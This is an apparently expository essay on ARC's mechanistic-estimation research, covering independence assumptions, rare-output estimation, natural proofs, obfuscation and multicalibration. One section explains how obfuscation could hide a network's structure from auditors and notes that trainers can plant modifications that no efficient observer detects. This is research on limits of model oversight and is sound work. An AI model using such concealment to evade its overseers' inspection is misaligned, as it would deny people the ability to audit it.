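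The dependence they ignored is present even in a single neuron. ReLU(x) is x multiplied by an indicator that is 1 when x is positive. If x is a standard Gaussian, ReLU(x) has mean 0.40, but presuming that the indicator is independent of x gives 1/2 × 0 = 0. In 2016, Kenji Kawaguchi proved without any such presumption that every local minimum is global for deep linear networks with squared loss. Every path in a linear network is always active, so this dependence doesn't arise. His result for ReLU networks still relied on an independence assumption.

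### One trained layer

A simple example shows why ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work on its two-layer networks when the second layer is trained. With a wide enough hidden layer and a suitable activation function, the second layer can learn to approximate the product of four independent standard Gaussian inputs, x1x2x3x4. This product has mean 0 and variance 1. A Gaussian's cumulants above the second are all 0. The product's third cumulant is also 0, but its fourth is 78 and its sixth is 49,440.

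Suppose the network then applies a ReLU to the product. If we know only the product's mean and variance and presume it is Gaussian, we estimate the mean output as 0.40. The true value is 0.20, because the product is usually close to zero and occasionally very large. Knowing the third cumulant wouldn't improve the estimate, since it is 0 for both distributions. If the network squared the product instead, the Gaussian estimate would be correct, because the mean of the square depends only on the product's mean and variance.

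The polynomial coefficients that ARC supplies as advice can be much simpler than cumulants, and all the coefficients needed fit in the advice if the hidden layer has more than 1/ε² neurons. In the product example, a single degree-four coefficient would describe the function completely, although its cumulants are enormous. A kind of description that is short for a random network is therefore not necessarily short for a trained one.

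ARC found the same contrast in the simpler problem of estimating the probability that k halfspaces with threshold 0 all return 1 on the same random point. For halfspaces chosen uniformly at random, ARC reported in 2025 that it could match sampling by approximating their product with a low-degree polynomial, adding one halfspace at a time. It had no general solution for halfspaces drawn from a lopsided Gaussian distribution, and it listed the case of halfspaces chosen by a learning algorithm as an open problem.

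Wu and colleagues trained a small student network to imitate a random teacher network of width 16, using cumulant propagation with K = 2 to estimate the loss at every step. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on random samples. They suggest that the estimates may get worse once the student is no longer random. Another possible reason is that sampling errors tend to average out over many steps, whereas the algorithm's errors may all be in the same direction. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

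### Rare outputs of trained transformers

In an earlier experiment, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) applied a presumption of independence to trained transformer language models with one, two and four layers. (This is Gabriel Wu, not Wilson Wu, the first author of the 2026 paper.) They fed the models random sequences of tokens from eight sources, such as English words or Python code, and tried to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely next token. They chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion runs, and found the true frequencies by running each model about 4 billion times on each source. The estimation methods were limited to about 65,000 runs.

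*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) records the 512 activations that the model multiplies by its last matrix to score the possible next tokens. It whitens these activations, which means transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then splits each recorded list into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. Presuming that the two parts are independent allows QLD to combine any first part with any second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into about 4 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these that produce the target token.

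Whitening removes correlation but not dependence. Suppose the two parts (a, b) are equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the model outputs the target token only if a + b = 2. The parts are uncorrelated and the token never appears, but recombining them gives it a probability of 1/16. Recombining can also underestimate the probability. If a and b are both 0 half the time and are otherwise independent random signs, they are again uncorrelated, but the true probability is 1/8 and recombining still gives 1/16.

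Wu and Hilton compared QLD with two kinds of importance sampling, which search for inputs that produce the token. The table gives the average loss over the eight sources, and lower is better. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fitted to the target token's score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
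| QLD (independent parts) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, tokens changed independently | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling by random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Presuming independence therefore did much better than plain sampling but worse than searching for inputs. Plain sampling could do no better than the constant guess. The benefit of presuming independence also depended on the source. In the four-layer model, QLD reduced the loss from 2.70 to 1.57 on English words, but only from 2.49 to 2.45 on capitalised words from Python code.

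When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its performance improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. If the two parts had been independent, the estimates would have kept approaching the true probabilities. Wu and Hilton conclude that a poor independence assumption limits the method. One can detect the dependence between the parts by testing whether the model's last matrix ranks the target token first.

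In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison on the same three models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which aren't available in practice, so Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates. They found that QLD systematically overestimates, most of all for the rarest tokens. This is the error in the first of the two examples, where recombining the parts produces combinations that never occur. Parulekar and Liu connect it to the activations' heavy tails. A few activations take extreme values far more often than a Gaussian would, and whitening doesn't necessarily remove these tails.

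Their own method starts with typical activations and moves towards the target in stages, multiplying the estimated probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before. It was less biased than QLD, and had a lower error for all three models under a loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally on a logarithmic scale. QLD did better under a loss that penalises underestimates severely, because it mostly errs by overestimating.

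Parulekar and Liu still presumed independence. Their method samples from a fitted distribution in which all the whitened activations are independent, though each has a heavier tail than a Gaussian. In their tuning runs, changing only the tails to Gaussian typically made the loss about five times as large. Some of their worst underestimates also occurred because the fitted distribution's tails didn't match the real ones. So part of the error in these estimates comes from the shape of the individual distributions, and the comparison doesn't show how much comes from dependence.

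The rarest cases are also hard to judge. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4 billion runs, so the estimate used as its true frequency is uncertain by almost half. The experiments show that the whitened activations of trained models are not independent enough for this task, but neither included an untrained transformer, so they don't show that training is the cause.

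### The same network before and after training

Giving the same network artificial inputs at many points during training can show what training changes. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, proposed that image classifiers first use low-order statistics of their inputs, such as means and covariances, and use higher-order ones only later. They demonstrated this in a single neuron that they could analyze mathematically, then in convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on small photographs. For these networks, they made a series of artificial datasets that imitated the real data more and more closely. Early in training, networks trained on the artificial data did about as well on real images as networks trained on real images.

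Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment. They trained networks on real images and tested them on artificial ones throughout training. In one version, they drew each pixel of an artificial "goldfish" independently from the values that pixel takes in real pictures of goldfish, so the image was a sample from the product of the marginals, given the class. In other versions, they also matched the covariances between pixels but left the images otherwise as random as possible.

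Early in training, the networks largely assigned the artificial images to the classes whose means and covariances they matched, even though the images look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs to a person. As training continued, the networks' loss on these images rose again, so matching these low-order statistics was no longer enough for correct classification.

Belrose and colleagues also edited real pictures of one class so that each pixel had the distribution typical of another class, while keeping most of the correlations between pixels. A picture of a dog edited to match goldfish is still recognisable as a dog. Between roughly the 16th and the 4,096th training step, the networks tended to assign the edited pictures to the new class, most often around step 512. At this stage, the distributions of individual pixels affected the networks' classifications more than the relationships between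 pixels did.

Belrose and colleagues offer an explanation that resembles the argument about random and chosen weights. They expand a network's average loss into a sum of terms, each a moment of the inputs times a derivative of the loss, divided by a factorial. At the start of training, the factorials make the high-order terms small. During training, the derivatives become correlated with the moments they multiply, so these terms can become large. They present this as motivation rather than proof, and the expansion doesn't strictly apply to ReLU networks, whose derivatives jump at 0.

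These experiments are the most direct evidence that training makes a network better at detecting dependence. They concern dependence among the pixels, not among the activations at a hidden layer. But the layers after a cut take activations as input much as the whole network takes pixels, and the same training process adjusts those layers, so I expect them to show a similar progression.

Some researchers have measured dependence among the activations themselves, often using the *total correlation*. This is 0 if the variables are independent and otherwise gives the information lost by replacing their joint distribution with the product of the marginals. *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations* (2020) found that the total correlation of a network's features follows a power law in the number of passes through the training data. If the total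 correlation is T nats, no test can distinguish the two distributions with an advantage above √(T/2), so a very small value would justify presuming independence for every possible later layer. A large value is less informative, because the later layers may not compute a test that detects the dependence.

Belrose and colleagues repeated their experiment with Pythia, a family of language models, using artificial text. In one version, they drew each token independently according to how often it appears in the training data, and in another they also reproduced the frequencies of adjacent pairs. At first the results resembled those for images, as the loss on artificial text fell and then rose during training. Later it fell again, to an even lower level. They attribute this to *in-context learning*, the ability of a language model to adjust its predictions to patterns earlier in the same text.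 The later models had become able to adapt to text whose tokens really are independent, and had not gone back to relying only on simple statistics. So a low loss on artificial data doesn't always show that the network can't distinguish it from real data.

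## Whether a network's structure can be hidden from every efficient observer

Shuffling tests can detect dependence among a trained network's activations, but passing any number of them does not prove independence, because the output of a good pseudorandom generator would pass them all.

### A dependence that only the network can detect

Hidden dependence would be harmless if the later layers couldn't detect it either, but they may contain information that a researcher's tests lack. Suppose the random input x has 128 bits, and the early layers compute y = fₛ(x), where f is a pseudorandom function and the key s is stored in the weights. To an efficient observer who sees x and y but not the key, their 256 bits look like independent coin flips. Suppose the later layers also store the key, compute fₛ(x) again, and output 1 if the result equals y. The network always outputs 1, but presuming independence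 gives that output a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸.

A researcher may have far more computing power than the later layers and still miss the dependence. So a failure to find structure justifies presuming independence only if the tests include the later layers with their actual weights. Sampling activations and looking for patterns is not enough.

### Natural proofs

An observer might detect more from a function's complete behaviour than from a few samples. Razborov and Rudich (1999), in *Natural Proofs*, proved a limit on what an observer can detect even then. They wanted to explain why nobody had shown that some problem in NP needs large circuits. Most attempts look for a property that a hard function has and no function with small circuits can have.

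Write a function from n bits to one bit as a table of 2ⁿ values. Razborov and Rudich consider properties that meet three conditions:

- *Constructivity*: an algorithm can check the property in time polynomial in the length of the table.
- *Largeness*: a random function has the property with probability at least 2^(−O(n)), which is one over a polynomial in the length of the table.
- *Usefulness*: no function with polynomial-size circuits has the property.

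They call a property natural if it meets the first two conditions or contains a narrower property that does. A natural property that is also useful would be a general detector of structure, because it would separate every function that small circuits can compute from a noticeable share of random functions.

Efficient detectors of structure exist for weak circuits. For any small AND/OR circuit with few layers, there is a way to fix most of the inputs that makes the output constant. For almost every random function, no way of fixing that many inputs does this. We can check whether a given function has this property by trying every way of fixing the inputs, since there are only 2^(O(n)) of them. Theorists used the same property to prove that such circuits can't compute parity.

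Razborov and Rudich showed that no natural property is useful against general circuits if strong enough pseudorandom generators exist. One generator with a k-bit seed is enough if it fools all circuits of size 2^(k^δ) for some δ > 0. They consider the existence of such a generator plausible because the best known factoring algorithms are slow enough.

The proof uses the tree construction of pseudorandom functions, with n levels instead of k, and keeps only the first bit at each leaf. The key then determines a table of 2ⁿ bits. Each function built this way has small circuits, so by usefulness it lacks the property, while a random function has it with probability at least 2^(−O(n)). Checking the property therefore distinguishes these tables from random ones. This test reads every leaf, so the hybrid argument replaces the strings in the tree one node at a time. There are about 2ⁿ nodes, so the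 test has an advantage of 2^(−O(n)) at some node. We can use this to break the generator with a circuit of size 2^(O(n)). If n is k^ε for some ε below δ, this circuit is smaller than the generator is supposed to withstand.

With a key of 1,600 bits and n = 40, for example, the table has about 1.1 trillion entries. The theorem concerns large k and doesn't guarantee security at this size, but it shows how an observer could read an entire table without noticing that a short key generated it.

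Razborov and Rudich proved unconditionally that no natural proof can show that the discrete logarithm, a standard hard problem in cryptography, requires exponential-size circuits. Such a proof would imply that a generator built from the problem is secure, but the property used in the proof would also break that generator.

One might hope to escape by using a property that very few functions have. Razborov and Rudich showed that this is impossible for a common kind of complexity measure μ, which is at most 1 on single variables and their negations, and for which combining two functions with AND or OR gives at most the sum of their values. Suppose μ(f) = t for a single function f. For any function g, we can write f as

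(g AND NOT(g XOR f)) OR (NOT g AND (g XOR f)).

If g is a random function, each of the four parts g, NOT(g XOR f), NOT g and g XOR f is random. If more than three quarters of all functions had μ below t/4, some g would give all four parts μ below t/4, and μ(f) would be below t. So at least a quarter of all functions have μ of t/4 or more. A measure that assigns high complexity to one function must therefore assign high complexity to many random functions too, which is the largeness condition.

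The theorem rules out a single efficient detector that works for every small circuit, but it doesn't imply that any particular network hides its structure. Neural networks are probably powerful enough for the theorem to apply to them. Threshold circuits of constant depth are a simple model of neural networks, and in 1997 Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed functions that such circuits can compute and that are pseudorandom if certain number-theoretic problems are hard.

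### When the weights are visible

ARC's estimators receive the weights as well as the network's behaviour. If the key of a pseudorandom function is stored plainly in the weights, an argument can refer to it, and the 1.1 trillion entries no longer look random. To keep the key hidden, someone would have to *obfuscate* the network, or rewrite it so that it computes the same function but is hard to understand.

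Cryptographers have a precise version of this idea called *indistinguishability obfuscation*. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) defines an obfuscator as an efficient randomized algorithm that turns a circuit C into another circuit with the same output on every input. The definition also requires that if two circuits C₀ and C₁ have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test, even one run on a quantum computer, can distinguish the obfuscated C₀ from the obfuscated C₁ with more than a negligible advantage.

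The circuit (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3) computes the same function as x1 AND (x2 AND (x3 AND 1)), and both have three gates. Presuming independence at each gate gives 1/16 for the first and the correct answer, 1/8, for the second. After obfuscation, no efficient observer can tell which one we started with. An efficient estimator that returns a number between 0 and 1 is itself a test, so its average estimate must be almost the same for both obfuscated circuits. It can't use the fact that x2 feeds two gates, because that fact is no longer recoverable. (With three inputs it can still find the answer by trying all eight settings, but this is impossible for a large circuit.)

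Winer describes indistinguishability obfuscation as preventing an efficient observer from learning anything except the program's input-output behaviour. The actual definition is weaker, and in 2001 Boaz Barak and his colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet Winer's description for every program. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees only that an obfuscated circuit reveals no more than the obfuscated version of any other equivalent circuit of the same size. This is still a problem for ARC, because it can hide the difference between a circuit whose structure is obvious and one whose structure isn't.

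Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to obfuscate every polynomial-size circuit if four problems are hard even for attackers with subexponential time:

- In certain pairs of algebraic groups used in cryptography, distinguish g^(ab) from a random element, given g, g^a and g^b.
- Solve linear equations modulo a prime when every equation contains a small error.
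- Solve linear equations modulo a prime when a small fraction of them contain arbitrary errors.
- Distinguish from random bits the output of a generator in which each output bit depends on a constant number of seed bits, and n seed bits give n^(1+τ) output bits for some τ > 0.

They later managed without the second assumption. A large quantum computer could solve the first problem, but cryptographers have also proposed obfuscators meant to resist quantum attacks. Known constructions are far too slow to use on a large network, but they make it unlikely that any efficient method could recover the structure of *every* network from its weights. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a model can sometimes modify it in ways no efficient observer can detect.

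### Recording structure while training creates it

ARC responds by no longer relying on the finished weights. Winer concedes that if an adversary could obfuscate those weights, mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. He proposes watching training and recording each new piece of structure as it enters the weights. This plan requires someone to be able to find a reason, while ARC's no-coincidence conjecture requires only that one exist.

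ARC states the plan as the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. A training algorithm T takes a random seed s, which includes the initial weights and the random choices of training data, and returns the parameters T(s). An explaining algorithm Q takes the same seed and returns the advice Q(s). The conjecture is:

> Every architecture M has an estimator A with the following property. For every training algorithm T, there is an explaining algorithm Q, with running time at most a constant multiple of T's, such that A, given T(s) and Q(s), meets the matching sampling principle's three conditions for every ε > 0. Here s is the seed, and the error and variance are averaged over seeds as well as contexts.

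Obfuscation does not hinder Q, because Q receives the same random bits as T. If T picks a key at random, builds a network around it and obfuscates the result, Q can copy the key into the advice. Obfuscation hides the key only from people who examine the network after training without having seen those bits. If Q takes as long as T, explaining the network doubles the total running time, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe.

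But the conjecture implies only that a suitable Q exists for each T, and reading T may not be enough to find it. If T were an obfuscated program containing a key, Q could contain the key too, but we might have no way to write Q. The conjecture thus moves the problem of hidden structure from the weights to the training algorithm. This is progress if the training algorithm is ordinary gradient descent, whose code is short and public. It helps less with structure in the training data, since nobody wrote the process that produced the data.

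ARC also doesn't require the estimator to check the advice. Suppose T tries many random settings of the parameters and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. Q can detect this but can't give a short proof of it, so the estimator has to use the advice without verifying it. ARC considers this acceptable because the conjecture already guarantees accuracy on average over training runs. Making the advice verifiable would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters, which is a factor of a trillion for a trillion-parameter network.

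The form the advice should take is an open question. Winer's Alignment Research Center (ARC) post uses AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, as an example. A short program and a random seed determine all of its weights, because the program only needs the rules of the games and the learning algorithm. In this respect the weights resemble a generator's output. But running the program means repeating all of the training, so Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. He admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

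### Why explaining might cost no more than training

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC argued for the time limit. If an explanation has no more parameters than the model, then a random search for the explanation should take no longer than a random search for the model. If training instead improves the model by small random changes, each change should require an equally small change to the explanation. ARC thought it plausible that gradient descent would behave similarly.

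The post also gives a counterexample to the premise. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. ARC estimates that the rule takes about 200 bits to write down, but explaining a correlation in the grid might require describing a pattern of 250 cells, which would make the explanation larger than the model. However, the pattern can cause a large correlation only if it appears often in random grids, so a search that takes as much computation as running the model should find it. ARC therefore conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding *and running* the model. It had neither a strong argument that this holds in the worst case nor a compelling counterexample.

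ARC proposed primality testing as a case study. A simple test checks whether a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. Every prime n passes for every a that n doesn't divide, but some composite numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, also pass for every a that shares no factor with them. A number can therefore pass for two different reasons. Mathematicians have found better randomized tests that tell the two cases apart, and ARC asked whether one could derive such a test mechanically from the simpler one. If distinguishing the reasons for a behaviour can be much harder than producing the behaviour, ARC's plan may not work.

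### What gradient descent can learn

Perhaps gradient descent can't create well-hidden structure. Suppose we label random inputs with the first bit of a pseudorandom function and train a network on the examples. If the network predicted new labels noticeably better than chance, training it and checking its predictions would efficiently distinguish the function from a random one, which the definition of pseudorandomness rules out. So gradient descent can't learn a pseudorandom function from examples, and neither can any other efficient algorithm.

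Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that if factoring and similar problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can learn every constant-depth threshold circuit from examples for every distribution of inputs. Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi reached a similar conclusion in 2021 for shallow ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs. They assumed that pseudorandom generators exist in which each output bit depends on only a few seed bits, which is close to the last of Jain, Lin and Sahai's assumptions. Small networks can therefore compute functions that training couldn't find from examples.

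In *Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs*, Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2016) showed how to turn a test for structure into a learning algorithm. Suppose we have a natural property useful against some class of circuits, and we want to learn a function f in that class. We use f as the "hard" function in the Nisan–Wigderson generator, even though it isn't hard. Each output of the generator, read as a truth table, then describes a function with fairly small circuits, so the property distinguishes the outputs from random tables. The Nisan–Wigderson proof turns this test into a circuit that predicts f slightly better than chance. Applying the same steps to an amplified version of f gives a circuit that computes f correctly on most inputs.

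The method works for circuit classes powerful enough to carry out the construction, and the learner must be able to query f on inputs of its choice. Carmosino and colleagues used it to learn constant-depth circuits with AND, OR, NOT and remainder-modulo-p gates, for any prime p, in slightly more than polynomial time.

If an efficient randomized algorithm could decide from a function's truth table whether the function has a circuit below a given size, another could find a fairly small circuit that agrees with the function on almost all inputs. This favours ARC's hope that finding structure, such as a small circuit, needn't be much harder than recognising it, but cryptographers expect that neither can be done efficiently for all circuits.

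Gradient descent is also weaker than the best efficient learners. Suppose the label is the parity of an unknown subset S of n random bits, written as 1 or −1. With squared loss, the only part of a weight's gradient that depends on S is the average of the label times g(x), where g is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. The 2ⁿ possible parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of these averages, summed over every possible S, add up to at most the mean of g². The typical size of an average is therefore at most 2^(−n/2) times that of g.

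For n = 100, this is about one part in 10¹⁵. Detecting an average that small would take around 10³⁰ examples. But each example is a linear equation modulo 2, so an algorithm that solves the equations directly needs only slightly more than 100 examples. Small subsets are much easier for gradient descent. There are only 161,700 sets of three bits out of 100, so the relevant average could be as large as one part in 400, which would take a few hundred thousand examples to detect.

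Parity was also the dependence in the XOR example that no test on fewer than n bits could detect. Gradient descent has trouble discovering such a dependence among a hundred bits, which is reassuring, but Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that this weakness isn't inherent to training by gradient descent. They showed how to construct, for any learning problem that some polynomial-time algorithm can solve, a network and initial weights with which stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on a few examples at a time) also solves it. The network emulates the other algorithm, so it can learn parities. The general guarantee no longer holds if each step averages over a large enough batch of examples.

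Abbe and Sandon designed the initial weights for this purpose, and ordinary random weights would almost certainly not have the same effect. But their result means that knowing a network was trained by gradient descent is not enough to rule out hidden structure. An argument against hidden structure would have to use facts about the network's initial weights, architecture or data.

Hardness of learning shows that training can't extract structure that no efficient algorithm can find in the data, but the structure it does find may still be hard to read from the finished weights. An efficient process can produce a result whose origin is difficult to recover, as multiplying two large primes does. It is an open question whether ordinary training does this, which is why ARC wants to watch the training process instead of inspecting the result.

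### Christiano's estimates

In August 2026, Paul Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director and, in *Returning to ARC*, divided its plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it, which he considers much riskier and puts at "less than 50-50".

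His evidence for the second bet is that mathematicians found and explained thousands of surprising phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated phenomena, and he hopes it can find their explanations too. But the mathematical record may be too favourable, because those phenomena were not chosen to be hard to explain. Cryptographers have spent decades designing computations that are easy to carry out and hard to explain afterwards. The record is more relevant if trained networks resemble number theory more than they resemble ciphers, and so far there is little evidence on this.

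Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to extend the methods to models trained on real-world data, and to produce mechanistic estimates that match ARC's targets, including for questions that sampling can't answer. The figure is his personal judgement and isn't derived from a calculation.

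Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC can't yet fully explain even the small models in its AlgZoo collection, one of which has 432 parameters, and he says that doing so would be a huge milestone.

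## Whether what remains after the known structure looks random

ARC plans to describe the structure that training has built and presume independence only for the rest. This could reconcile the three views. The plan allows for the dependence that training creates, keeps independence as the default for whatever has not been described, and could use pseudorandomness to decide when that default is safe.

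Winer's Alignment Research Center post similarly says he would like to treat a trained network's weights as a typical draw from some new distribution, so that estimators designed for typical networks would work again. He borrows the idea from *sophistication*, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which a given string is a typical member. A random string has almost no sophistication, because it is a typical member of the set of all strings of its length, and a short program can specify that set.

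### The regularity theorem

For functions, a split into structure and a random-looking remainder always exists. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved this for any function g on a finite set, any distribution over that set and any class F of tests. If g and the tests take values between −1 and 1, the theorem is:

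> For every ε > 0 there is a function h, also with values between −1 and 1, that combines at most 1/ε² tests from F and satisfies |E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))]| ≤ ε for every f in F.

By the theorem, g is the sum of a simple function h and a remainder g − h that has almost no correlation with any test. However complicated g is, h is simple relative to the tests. But h need not be close to g. If g is a random function, h can be 0 everywhere, in which case the remainder is g itself.

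The algorithm that constructs h starts with h = 0 and looks for a test f whose correlation with the remainder, E[f(g − h)], is above ε or below −ε. It adds εf to h if the correlation is positive, subtracts εf if it is negative, and looks again. When no such test is left, h has the required property.

To see why the algorithm must stop, consider the mean squared error E[(g − h)²], which is at most 1 at the start. After one step it becomes

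E[(g − h − εf)²] = E[(g − h)²] − 2ε·E[f(g − h)] + ε²·E[f²].

The middle term subtracts at least 2ε², because the correlation is above ε, and the last term adds at most ε², so the squared error falls by at least ε² at every step. It can't fall below 0, so there are at most 1/ε² steps, or 400 for ε = 0.05. The sum of tests may go outside the range from −1 to 1, so Trevisan and his colleagues cut off h at those limits, and a slightly longer calculation gives the same bound.

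Suppose g is the majority of three fair bits, written as 1 or −1, and each test reads a single bit. The majority equals (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2, so its correlation with each bit is 1/2. With ε = 0.05, and ignoring the cut-off, the algorithm takes nine steps for each bit, adding 0.05 times that bit at each step, and stops after 27 steps. The remainder is 0.05(x1 + x2 + x3) − 0.5x1x2x3, which is mostly the parity of the three bits. It looks random to tests that read one bit, but a test that multiplies all three has a correlation of −0.5 with it.

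### Applying the theorem to a layer

Presuming independence is an assumption about a joint distribution, but the theorem is about functions. Trevisan and colleagues apply it to distributions by treating a distribution's probabilities as the values of a function. They compare a distribution over n-bit strings with the uniform distribution, but their theorem allows any starting distribution, so we can use the product of the marginals instead.

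Let P be the joint distribution of a layer's activations, rounded to finitely many values, and let Q be the product of their marginals. Suppose no outcome v is more than 2ᵏ times as likely under P as under Q. Then g(v) = P(v)/(2ᵏQ(v)) lies between 0 and 1, and the theorem gives a simple h that approximates g for the tests in F. If we draw independent activations from Q and keep each sample with probability h(v), the samples we keep are indistinguishable from real activations by those tests. This is a literal version of the proposal, in which h describes the known structure and everything else is independent.

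For the three XOR bits, k is 1 because each of the four possible triples has probability 1/4 instead of 1/8. If F includes the parity test, h can be 1 on those triples and 0 on the other four.

However, the number of steps the theorem allows grows very quickly with k. The mean of g is only 2⁻ᵏ, so keeping the error in the final estimate to ε requires applying the theorem with an error of ε/2ᵏ, which allows up to 4ᵏ/ε² steps. Suppose a layer has 200 fair bits that form 100 identical pairs. Then k is 100 and the bound exceeds 10⁶⁰ steps, even though "the bits come in equal pairs" describes the dependence completely. A wide layer can easily have this much dependence. The dependence may still have a short description, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

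### Dense models and the primes

Number theorists had already used a similar theorem to prove that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions, which are lists of equally spaced numbers such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Szemerédi's theorem guarantees such progressions in any set that contains a constant fraction of the integers, but the primes are too sparse for it to apply directly.

*Dense Subsets of Pseudorandom Sets* (Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues, 2008) outlines how Ben Green and Terence Tao proved that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions. Green and Tao found a pseudorandom set R in which the primes make up a constant fraction. Their *dense model theorem* then gives a set M that contains a constant fraction of all integers and is indistinguishable from the primes for the relevant tests. By Szemerédi's theorem, M contains a constant fraction of all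 progressions of any given length. If the primes contained no progressions of that length, the tests would distinguish them from M, so the primes must contain some.

In the general version, D and R are distributions, and D is *δ-dense* in R if no outcome is more than 1/δ times as likely under D as under R. If D is δ-dense in R, and R fools a class of tests somewhat larger than F, then tests in F can't distinguish D from some distribution M that has density close to δ in the uniform distribution, up to an error of order ε/δ.

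Trevisan and colleagues derive this from the regularity theorem. They let g represent D within R, find a simple h that approximates g there, and apply h to the whole domain. Since h is simple and R is pseudorandom, h has about the same mean on the whole domain as on R. Weighting the domain by h therefore produces a dense M. Earlier proofs either required R to fool tests whose complexity grew exponentially with 1/ε or didn't construct M.

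In a network, D could be the activations on inputs that meet some condition, such as pictures of dogs. Suppose the activations over all inputs look independent, and a fraction δ of inputs meet the condition. By the same argument, the activations on those inputs look like a δ-dense part of the product of the marginals. They may not look independent, but they look no more constrained than if we had kept a fraction δ of samples from that product.

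This works only for conditions that aren't too rare. Reingold and colleagues consider a pseudorandom generator whose seed an adversary has restricted to a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of the possible seeds. If that fraction is noticeable, the output looks like a string missing only t bits of randomness. If the fraction is smaller than the tests' advantage ε, the output could be constant. For a condition that holds once in a million inputs, ε would have to be well below 10⁻⁶.

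### Predictions that no test can refute

Researchers who study fairness in algorithms arrived at the same condition while working on a different problem. A program that predicts each patient's chance of surviving for five years is *calibrated* if about 70 per cent of the patients to whom it gives a 70 per cent chance survive that long, and likewise for other predictions. A calibrated program can still be too optimistic about one group and too pessimistic about another. *Multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and her colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group that a chosen class of tests can identify.

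Multiaccuracy, which ARC once considered requiring of its estimators, is weaker. It requires only that the average prediction in each group be right. According to *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023), multiaccuracy is equivalent to the condition in the regularity theorem, with the true probabilities as g, the predictions as h, and the groups as the tests.

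*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) restated these requirements in terms of pseudorandomness. A tester receives a patient's record and an outcome, which is either what really happened or the result of a coin flip weighted by the program's predicted probability. The predictions are *outcome indistinguishable* if no tester in the class can tell the two cases apart with an advantage above ε.

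How hard this is to achieve depends on what else the tester may see:

- If it sees only the record and the outcome, the requirement is essentially multiaccuracy.
- If it also sees the prediction for that patient, the requirement is essentially multicalibration.
- A stronger tester may ask for predictions about any other patients it chooses.
- The strongest may read the program's code.

For the first two kinds of tester, the program's size needs to grow only linearly in the testers' size and polynomially in 1/ε. For the last two, the size of the program Dwork and colleagues construct grows exponentially in 1/ε². They also show that, under plausible assumptions about hard problems, no construction can keep the program's size polynomial in both the testers' size and 1/ε.

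One of their examples resembles ARC's default. In it, half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient tester can tell which half a patient is in. A program that gives every patient a 50 per cent chance of survival passes, although the true probabilities are all 0 or 1. Winer's gambler assigns the same probability to an unknown value of the Liouville function, but Winer states neither a class of testers nor a bound on the error.

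### What low loss guarantees

Training can produce multicalibrated predictions even when multicalibration is not an explicit objective. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) considered ReLU networks with n neurons that predict a label y of 0 or 1. Their tests, called auditors, are networks with k neurons that receive the input x and the prediction f(x).

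If an auditor c has correlation β with the prediction error y − f(x), then adding βc to the prediction reduces the mean squared loss by at least β², by the same algebra as in the regularity theorem. A network with n + k + 2 neurons can compute this improved prediction. So if the best network of that size is hardly better than the best network with n neurons, the errors of an n-neuron network with nearly minimal loss can't correlate strongly with any auditor.

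The best achievable loss never rises as n grows, and it stays between 0 and 1. So there are at most (k + 2)/α values of n at which adding k + 2 neurons lowers it by more than α. At every other n, if a network's loss is within ε of the best achievable loss, its errors have a correlation of at most √(α + ε) with any auditor.

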